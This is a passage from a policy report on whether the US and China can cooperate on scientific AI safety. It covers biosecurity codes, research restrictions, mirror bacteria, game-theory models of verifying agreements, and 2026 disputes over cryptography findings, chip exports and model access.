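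### How the Tianjin Guidelines were made

While the US and Chinese governments were trading accusations about Wuhan, scientists from both countries were writing a common code of conduct. According to Tianjin University, the idea came from the Chinese government, which proposed a model code for biological scientists in 2015. The university's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy drafted one, and China and Pakistan submitted it to a review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2016, with a follow-up in 2018.

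In January 2021 Tianjin began intensive work on the draft with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of the world's science academies. The US State Department and the Chinese Foreign Ministry both supported the project, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021). The three partners held two workshops with scientists from universities and industry on four continents and, according to CGTN (2021), more than 30 rounds of discussion. In all, scientists from 21 countries took part.

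The result was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a set of ten principles:

1. Meet ethical standards.
2. Obey laws and regulations.
3. Conduct research with integrity.
4. Respect the subjects of research.
5. Manage risks throughout a project.
6. Take part in education and training.
7. Share findings, with care for possible misuse.
8. Engage the public.
9. Have institutions supervise research.
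10. Cooperate internationally.

The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines on 7 July 2021. Its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) has six signatures, including those of Depei Liu, a Chinese medical scientist, and Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration. In September, China sent the guidelines to the United Nations as an official document. The partnership's *Biological Weapons Convention Should Endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* called on the convention's members to endorse them too, but the convention's 2022 review conference ended without doing so.

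No published study appears to show that a laboratory changed its conduct because of the guidelines. Such a change would be hard to demonstrate because the ten principles set no measurable requirements, and a well-run laboratory could adopt them all without changing its routine. They call for someone training a biological design tool to consider the risks but don't specify which risks should stop a release.

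How the partners worked may be more useful than the text. Experts in one country came to accept a draft from the other's government after an international body joined as a partner and scientists from many countries revised it. The two ministries could help without signing anything. This is cooperation at the level of exchange, although the guidelines also give national authorities a common starting point for their own codes.

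### How many papers do they still write together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. It also counts AI safety papers with co-authors at both American and foreign organisations. By that count, China overtook Britain as America's largest foreign partner in 2017 and still led in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-author.

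For AI research as a whole, Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found roughly four times as many US-China collaborations in 2021 as in 2010. But the total grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the slowest annual growth of the period.

In 2015, Chinese scientists became the most frequent foreign co-authors of American scientists across all fields. Joint papers have declined since 2018, while China's collaboration with the European Union has continued to grow, according to CSIS. In 2018, the US Justice Department started its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to the prosecution of several university scientists.

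In the life sciences, the best evidence is about scientists' output rather than the number of joint papers. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders with undisclosed foreign ties. The economist Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared American life scientists who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had partners elsewhere. Those with Chinese partners became less productive after the investigations began. This suggests that the investigations harmed American science, though the comparison does not measure how much sharing of secrets they may have prevented.

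Counts like these are based on authors' addresses, not their nationalities, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. A paper can also count as "joint" because a single scientist holds posts in both countries. When a paper has authors in three countries, Bucknall and colleagues count it once for each foreign country, so their totals overstate the number of separate papers. Journals also publish work a year or more after it is done, so none of the counts can yet reflect what happened in 2026.

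### New limits on money, data and travel

In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of basic research at American universities, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on work with flagged Chinese institutions and their employees, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). The ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a news report quoted in *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (SEJ, 2026).

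The Pentagon widened its own blacklist the same month. The list now has 130 foreign institutions, 88 of them in mainland China, and for the first time includes Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of the country's best civilian universities. Scientists with Pentagon funding may not collaborate with listed institutions or use their equipment. *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the department gave no evidence about individual institutions. Audits of American universities followed, and more than 80 collaborations had ended by October, according to a press release from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (Moolenaar, 2026).

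In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule that would stop federal money from supporting any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with certain foreign countries and entities (quoted in Inside Government Contracts, *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework*, 2026). NASA has worked under a similar restriction on bilateral projects with China since 2011, but the new rule would cover every federal agency. According to the Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), the proposal drew almost half a million comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the Washington Post analysed were negative. A temporary funding law delayed it from October to December, and it was still a proposal in early December (McLean, *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific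 research, experts say*, 2026).

The word "multilateral" could matter a great deal for AI standards. If Singapore invited laboratories from a dozen countries to compare tests for biological uplift, and one of them was Chinese, an American university might be unable to use its federal grant to take part. Physicists have raised the same problem. Song (2026), in *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*, quotes David Miller, who worked on the discovery of the Higgs boson and expects such experiments to continue "without American leadership".

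Supporters of the restrictions have a serious argument, because research funded by American taxpayers has helped Chinese institutions with military links, and universities have often failed to notice. The House Select Committee on the CCP uses its investigations to make this case in *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) and wants Congress to pass further limits. But a ban based on a partner's address treats a project on safer laboratories the same as one on missile materials. China's commerce ministry condemned the Pentagon's list as discriminatory and promised "necessary measures" in response, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026).

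Both governments also restrict data. China's Data Security Law of 2021 made it harder for foreigners to work with Chinese data, and scientists there need official approval to send human genetic material abroad. In April 2025 the NIH closed its controlled databases, which hold sensitive information such as patients' genomes, to institutions in China. The following month it stopped American grant holders from passing any of their funding to foreign partners. Executive Order 14292, described earlier, ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in China.

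Travel is similarly uneven. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 124,000 Chinese students attended American graduate schools in 2023, while only 469 Americans were studying in China. In May 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. Three months later Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome, which left applicants unsure which policy applied. China has made it easier for young foreign scientists to get visas, but some Americans fear being unable to leave, which is why the science agreement includes a clause on exit bans. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries, and wants researchers to be able to attend without risking future travel.

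### Mirror life

The most recent test of whether scientists in both countries can agree on restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins contain left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would contain the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, one whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably be unable to infect it. The scientists thought such an organism was at least a decade away. They asked laboratories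 not to try to make one unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and funders not to pay for attempts.

The signatories worked in several countries, including the United States and China. They included Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, so both universities behind the Tianjin Guidelines were represented. Some signatories had a personal stake, including Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her work towards a mirror cell.

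Scientists found it easier to agree about mirror bacteria themselves than about the research that could lead to them. Mirror molecules may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The most difficult case is the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in cells, so a mirror version could mass-produce such drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, a leading maker of mirror enzymes, has argued against broad limits on this research. Some Western chemists share his concern, so the disagreement does not follow national lines.

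Mirror life was a favourable case for restraint because no company sold a mirror bacterium, no army was known to want one, and an escaped organism would threaten its maker as much as anyone else. Biological design tools already have users and commercial value, so they would be much harder to give up. Mirror life is more comparable to abilities that no tool yet has, where scientists could specify a limit before anyone depends on crossing it. They may have less time than the decade estimated in 2024, because AI has since become much better at research.

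## Why might rivals refuse rules that would benefit both?

Two governments can both prefer a common standard to none and still fail to maintain one. Each may gain by cheating, or may only fear that the other will. Inspections could show whether each side is complying, but they can also expose secrets, making a state easier to attack. These problems are mildest for rules that keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and most severe for rules on discoveries that one state could use against the other.

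### Two games with almost the same scores

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody should openly release biological design tools above a certain level of danger. Each government can hold its own laboratories to this standard or ignore it. The table gives invented scores for how much a government likes each outcome.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the standard | 3 each | 3 each |
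| Both ignore it | 1 each | 1 each |
| A government keeps it alone | 0 | 0 |
| A government ignores it alone | 4 | 2 |

The only difference is what a government gets when it ignores the standard while its rival complies. The government's laboratories win the users and prestige that its rival gave up, but the released tool makes misuse more likely everywhere. The government scores this outcome 4 if it values the head start more than it fears the danger, and 2 if it fears the danger more.

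In the prisoner's dilemma, Washington does better by ignoring a shared standard whatever Beijing does. If Beijing keeps the standard, Washington scores 4 by ignoring it and 3 by keeping it. If Beijing ignores it, Washington scores 1 by ignoring it and 0 by keeping it. Beijing faces the same choice, so both governments ignore the standard and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by keeping it. Trust doesn't solve this, because a government certain that its rival would keep the standard would still score higher by ignoring it.

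In the assurance game, Washington's best choice depends on what it expects from Beijing. If it is sure Beijing will keep the standard, it prefers to keep it too, because that scores 3 rather than 2. If it thinks there is only a 40% chance of that, it can expect an average of 1.2 from keeping the standard and 1.4 from ignoring it. With these scores, each government has reason to comply only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. Two governments that both want the standard could therefore abandon it because of a misunderstanding.

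Rules against terrorists probably resemble the assurance game. Neither government gains much if its own DNA suppliers sell to people planning an attack, though a lax supplier may win some business. Limits on research with military value look more like the prisoner's dilemma. But officials cannot directly observe each other's preferences, and a mistake about them can be enough to prevent cooperation. If Washington would prefer to comply as long as Beijing does, but believes Beijing is tempted to cheat, it will expect cheating and ignore the standard too.

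Talks and published rules may be enough to solve an assurance problem, in which each government would follow the rules if it knew the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by cheating whatever the other did, so governments also need a reason to fear the consequences.

### Why slow detection undermines an agreement

One such reason is that governments have to deal with each other again. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end, and each permanently abandons the standard once it discovers that the other has cheated. A cheater scores 4 instead of 3 in each round until its rival finds out, then 1 instead of 3 in every round after that.

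Whether a government gains by cheating depends on how much it cares about later rounds. Economists measure this with a discount factor, written δ, which is the value today of one point in the next round. A government with a δ of 0.9 values a point next round at 0.9 points now, and a point two rounds away at 0.81.

If the rival discovers cheating after *k* rounds, the totals are:

- Keeping the standard: 3 / (1 − δ)
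- Cheating: (4 − 3δ^k) / (1 − δ)

A government does at least as well by keeping the standard when δ^k is at least one third, which requires a discount factor δ of at least (1/3)^(1/k). If the rival discovers cheating after one round (k = 1), a discount factor of about 0.33 is enough, so even a rather impatient government will comply. If discovery takes four rounds, the government needs a discount factor of about 0.76, and if it takes twelve, about 0.91. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would keep the standard if its rival could detect cheating within three rounds, but not if detection took four.

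Slow detection gives a cheater longer to collect its gains and delays the punishment, which makes the punishment count for less. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden from Western governments for about 15 years, which left Soviet leaders little reason to worry about being caught.

AI may also lead governments to look less far ahead. Officials who expect a rival to make a decisive breakthrough within two years will give little weight to the benefits of cooperation after that. The faster they expect AI to improve, the faster they must be able to detect cheating.

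The model unrealistically assumes that a government eventually discovers all cheating and never accuses an innocent rival. A university might release a forbidden tool by mistake, and ending cooperation for good would then punish both countries for an accident. Carrying out the threat also hurts the government that ends the agreement, since it too drops from 3 points to 1. It may prefer to overlook a violation, and a rival that expects this will be less afraid to cheat.

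The model also treats each country as a single player and gives every round the same stakes. American and Chinese companies have their own interests, and a government may not know what its laboratories are doing. A single discovery could be worth more than all later rounds combined, and then the threat of ending cooperation would not deter either country.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

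The scores so far are based only on each government's own result. But rivals also care about who gains more, which political scientists call a concern with relative gains. This can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose each government in the assurance game subtracts half of its rival's score from its own. If both keep the standard, each now gets only 1.5, but a government that ignores it alone still gets 2 because its rival scores 0. Ignoring the standard is also better if the rival ignores it. With these scores, ignoring it becomes the better choice in both cases once a government subtracts more than a third of its rival's score. Neither government has to be so hostile that it would harm the other regardless of the damage to itself.

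National research programmes give both governments a reason to weigh their own gains against their rival's. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with federal scientific data, train scientific models and connect AI agents to automated laboratories. The mission's priority fields include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The department aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

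China's cabinet, the State Council, published its AI Plus plan in August 2025. The plan covers six broad areas, from industry to public services, and science and technology come first. It calls for large scientific models, shared research datasets and AI upgrades to major research facilities. International cooperation is also one of the six, so the plan presents AI both as a source of Chinese strength and as something China will share.

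If either programme succeeds, a lead of even a few months could matter for medicines, materials and weapons. A common standard could also affect the two countries unequally. A limit on the most capable models would restrict the leader first, so the follower could catch up while the leader waited. A limit on open release would disadvantage China more at present, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Each government can therefore propose a rule that seems neutral but mainly restrains the other.

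The pursuit of advantage does not always prevent agreement. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that governments use arms control to seek disarmament, stability and advantage, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three when it negotiated limits on missile defences. The US and China could similarly reach an agreement on scientific AI while each sought some advantage, if each got a restriction it wanted on the other, such as American limits on secret models in exchange for Chinese limits on open ones.

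### Why inspections may make matters worse

The speed of detection is fixed in the repeated game, but in practice a government can help its rival detect cheating sooner by admitting inspectors. If it has nothing to hide, both sides could then stop worrying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom do this, even though arms races are expensive and an agreement could leave both sides better off.

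One explanation is that inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also sees how the state defends it. A workable agreement must therefore be transparent enough to catch cheating while keeping the inspected state secure enough that its rival is not tempted to exploit what the inspectors learn.

Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model where one state may secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future rounds, the first state will resist the temptation to arm in secret if:

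*chance that cheating comes to light × value lost when the agreement ends ≥ expected gain from arming − cost of arming*

A state can discover a rival's cheating through monitoring or when the new weapon appears. Better monitoring makes detection more likely, so there is a minimum level of monitoring below which no agreement works. But there may also be a maximum, above which the watching state would do better to use what it has learned to attack or to start arming itself. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

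The model has three possible outcomes. If a state can monitor its rival well enough with its own satellites and spies, the two can agree without inspections. If it cannot, they can still agree as long as inspections reveal few other secrets. If inspections would reveal too much, they will not agree.

One argument holds that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always reach some agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however little they trusted each other. A state could give its rival enough access to catch any violation. On this view, the secrets surrounding a dangerous technology can be a greater obstacle to agreement than the technology itself.

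Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to search the palaces where he lived and question the office that ran his personal security, which had also hidden the weapons programmes. Senior American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had something to hide.

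Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the interwar years. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft. Wider limits would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

Inspecting a frontier AI company would be awkward for similar reasons. An inspector who came to check a model's biological abilities might learn how the company trained it, which military customers used it and how the company protected its parameters. Those details could help a rival copy or steal the model. A government that considers AI vital to its security might fear that almost as much as an attack on a military base.

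Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to reach agreements more easily, because outsiders can learn more about them without inspections. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage against the secretive Soviet Union. AI partly reverses these positions. American researchers can download and test China's best open-weight models, while Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the strongest American models. Beijing may therefore have more to gain than Washington from inspections of released models, though neither side can examine the other's unreleased ones.

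Other scholars doubt that monitoring is the main obstacle. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that one has to ask why adversaries would negotiate an agreement before asking how to enforce it. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to undermine it.

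Coe and Vaynman would reply that a state's intentions matter little if its rival would immediately catch it cheating. That is persuasive only where such monitoring exists, and most scientific AI doesn't have it yet. Still, Trachtenberg's conclusion is too broad for this subject, because two governments can disagree about the world order and both want to stop terrorists from getting a virus, and neither has to reveal its military plans to screen DNA orders.

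### Telling civilian uses from military ones

Nearly every technology is dual-use, yet states have managed to limit some technologies. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains the difference by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy.

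Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so states need closer inspections. High integration makes those inspections more dangerous, because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. The table gives examples of their findings.

| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
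| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range ballistic missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: limits are possible, with restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements need intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the combination of hard-to-recognise military use and a wide range of uses a "dead zone" for cooperation.

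Beneficial and harmful uses of biological design tools are very hard to distinguish because the same file can help someone make a vaccine or a toxin. A laboratory's training data may offer some evidence, since a model trained on viruses that infect humans deserves more attention than one trained on heat-resistant enzymes. But laboratories also have good medical reasons to study such viruses.

Integration is more favourable because biological design tools, though common in biology, do not run air defences or banks. An inspector who examined one would see trade secrets and perhaps unpublished research, but would probably learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In this respect the tools most resemble nuclear technology, where states have accepted close inspections. The comparison is too favourable, though, because a trained model is much easier to hide than uranium.

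General research agents are much closer to the dead zone. An agent that plans a chemistry experiment may also write software, search for security flaws and analyse intelligence. Its developer's computers may serve both hospitals and an army. An inspector with enough access to rule out every forbidden use would see a large part of what the country does with AI.

How a government organises its research can affect how easily a rival can inspect it. The Genesis Mission runs partly through the Department of Energy's national laboratories, some of which also design nuclear weapons. Chinese experts could find it very hard to examine a harmless biology model at one of those weapons laboratories, but much easier to examine the same model at a university hospital. Governments that wanted to allow inspections could keep biological tools on separate systems, though they would lose some of the benefit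 of combining them with other tools.

Widely used technologies also tend to be valuable, which complicates Vaynman and Volpe's evidence. States may have refused to limit drones because they wanted drones, and inspection problems may have mattered little. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome, but the overlap between wide use and value makes it hard to say how much of the dead zone is due to inspection problems.

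Whether rivals refuse a standard also depends on what it covers. Unlike a ban on dangerous uses of a general agent, a rule that the agent be tested for one ability before release would not require knowledge of everything people do with it. Both theories were written to explain limits on states' weapons, so they give more reason for pessimism about binding rules on what governments do themselves than about matching rules for companies and their customers.

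### The cryptography findings of December 2026

The secret weaknesses that AI found in cryptography are a hard test for cooperation. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about the weaknesses, which each company had found separately while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

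The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of a new threat from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that the head of the American internet company Cloudflare said the company was also briefed. None of these public accounts mentions a warning to China.

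On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to replace their encryption faster. Three days later, the companies had still not disclosed the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Outside experts have guessed which algorithms are affected, but nobody has officially confirmed their guesses.

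Anthropic and OpenAI state that the secret weaknesses are unrelated to the papers on lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November, and Britain's cyber agency also treats them as separate. Lattices are grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the new post-quantum standards. The papers include a theoretical quantum attack, which outside cryptographers judged to be no threat to cryptography in use. The lattice results are public, so Chinese cryptographers can read and check them like anyone else.

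Unpublished findings about weaknesses in encryption are a shared danger because banks, companies and governments in many countries use the same methods. If criminals learned to exploit a weakness, they could threaten people in both China and the United States. But a state that knows of a weakness before its rival may be able to read the rival's messages until the rival changes its encryption. It may also be able to read older messages it intercepted and stored. The advantage lasts longer if the rival does not know which method to replace.

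Officials on both sides have described a mixture of shared and competing interests. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, as saying that AI companies should act in the interest of "the American people and the world". He also called their cooperation with the government essential to American commercial leadership and national security.

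A month earlier, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had called AI cyber risks a common challenge that needed new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). But China's state security minister had already named American models as a threat to China's infrastructure.

The American response has leaned towards control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused their AI cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency is also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at important findings. Since the NSA also breaks foreign codes, Beijing could reasonably suspect that the agency's code-breakers would learn of some flaws before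 anyone fixed them.

Soghoian, an independent security expert, argues in the Reuters report that the restrictions will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. By some estimates in the report, Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, an American secret might last for months, while replacing encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030.

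Soghoian's objection is strong against a permanent monopoly but weaker against a short delay. Even a few months of secrecy can give defenders time to replace the most important systems before attackers know where to look. But if the companies pause research, they may miss other weaknesses that a rival then finds first.

If the two governments nevertheless agreed to tell each other about every such weakness within 30 days, each would be tempted to keep the most valuable ones secret, and the other would have almost no way to notice. A mathematical discovery leaves no physical evidence to detect, and a rival that later found the same weakness could not tell how long the other had known. In the repeated game, *k* could be so large that the threat of punishment would not deter cheating.

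Inspections would not help much either. To confirm that a laboratory had found no weaknesses, an inspector would have to read its results and would learn of any weakness it had found. This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because the inspection itself would give away the advantage.

Rivals can share the remedy for an encryption weakness much more easily than the discovery of the weakness itself. The NSA's advice to adopt post-quantum encryption is public, so a Chinese bank can follow it without knowing which older method is weak. The two governments could agree to pass on such advice quickly, even if neither would promise to reveal how an attack worked.

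## Which current disputes stand in the way?

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in 2026 despite their governments' disputes over chips, access to models, copying and open-weight releases. These disputes make it much harder to agree on managed access and limits on open release, because a restriction that one government proposes for safety can look to the other like an attempt to hold back its industry. None of the disputes is about screening DNA orders, which is one reason to expect more progress there.

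| 2026 | Talks | Restrictions and accusations |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Anthropic limits its Mythos model to selected partners, none of them Chinese |
| May | Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue | |
| June | | Washington restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models |
| July | | American officials accuse the Chinese company Moonshot of copying and threaten sanctions |
| September | First AI talks; agreement on an incident channel | Three American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying |
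| October | | Washington tells civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI |
| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Washington restricts remote access to chips |
| December | | Congress prepares to ban more chip sales |

### Chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, issued a rule to close this gap.

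The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of computing power. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, rates at about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several buildings. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

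Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The government may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the United States, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

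Washington argues that banning a company from buying a chip achieves little if the company can still use it over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipments. It also refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", which supports the view that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

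China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning it applies American law to dealings between China and other countries. Its spokesperson also accused Washington of interfering with China's scientific cooperation abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

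The rule is poorly targeted for scientific safety because it depends on where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it uses. Stan lists exemptions for American companies that file monthly reports and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, but none for medical or safety research. A Shanghai company that rents a thousand H100s to look for medicines exceeds the threshold, but a small model that designs toxins does not. Evo 2's developers used more than 2,000 H100s, but most biological design tools need far fewer.

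### Do chip controls give Washington leverage?

The chip controls would help Washington obtain a common standard only if China wanted the chips badly and Washington were willing to relax the controls in return. China does seem to want them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged in July that the Chinese company Moonshot had used servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. If true, this suggests that Moonshot could not easily replace them. Washington's advantage may not last. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026), a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power.

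There is less sign that Washington would relax its export controls. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that the AI risk talks should not cover export controls. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official quoted in the paper who favours tighter controls, argues the same.

Congress may also take the decision on chip exports away from the president. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Washington currently allows sales of the previous generation case by case. Beijing had already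 denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The current controls give American companies a head start but leave American negotiators very little to bargain with. If the Act becomes law, the president could not offer to lift its ban in exchange for a safety commitment.

They also give Beijing reasons to doubt American motives. The Treasury, which leads the AI talks for Washington, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council. The Bureau of Industry and Security released it six days after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described his hopes for the dialogue, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. In September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

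Some American writing lends support to Chinese suspicion. McGuire wants the talks to produce safety agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that he expects the heavier burden to fall on China.

Still, China did not cancel the Shenzhen meeting, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but asked for consultation in the same statement. Chip controls therefore do not seem to prevent exchange. They are more likely to disrupt talks about rules, because a licence for dangerous biology models would look much like a licence for chips.

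### Mythos, Fable and the denial of technology

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had discovered software flaws nobody knew about. The company kept Mythos from the general public but let selected organisations use it to repair their own systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, but none were Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

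On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public. The Washington Examiner links the government's pressure on the company to a hacking incident connected with China. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

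The American case for such limits is strong, because a list of unknown software flaws is equally useful for defence and attack. A Chinese bank might use Mythos only to protect its customers, but Anthropic could not reliably check whether anyone had passed the results to Chinese intelligence.

China's complaint is also reasonable. Chinese companies benefit when a Glasswing partner repairs software they also use. But the project does nothing for software that only Chinese organisations use, which foreign attackers with a similar model could search for flaws. To Beijing, it looks as if a rival is keeping the best tool and deciding who may use it to defend themselves.

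Fable's safeguards block dangerous questions regardless of who asks them, whereas the June order restricted users by nationality, so it also affected a foreign hospital that wanted help with paperwork. But the order covered allies as well as China, so it is poor evidence of a plan aimed at Beijing. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic declined in September to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for testing before release. British officials reportedly feared that American AI companies were falling in line with their government's protectionism. If even a close ally can lose early access to a model it wants to test, joint testing by the United States and China is a distant prospect.

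These events matter for scientific AI because managed access depends on deciding who qualifies. If a well-run laboratory in Tianjin could never qualify for an American biology tool, Beijing would regard managed access as an export ban. It would do so even if the American company had an honest reason for refusing, such as being unable to verify what the laboratory does.

MacCarthy and Schonander would leave Chinese access to the latest American models off the agenda. They quote Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, who calls such access "politically radioactive". Leaving it out is sensible for Mythos, whose best-known ability is finding exploitable flaws. It works less well for biological tools, because the two governments could hardly adopt a common standard for managed access without discussing which foreign scientists may have it.

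### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger AI model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers everywhere use the technique, often on their own models. The dispute is over allegations that Chinese companies secretly distilled American models, against the owners' terms of use.

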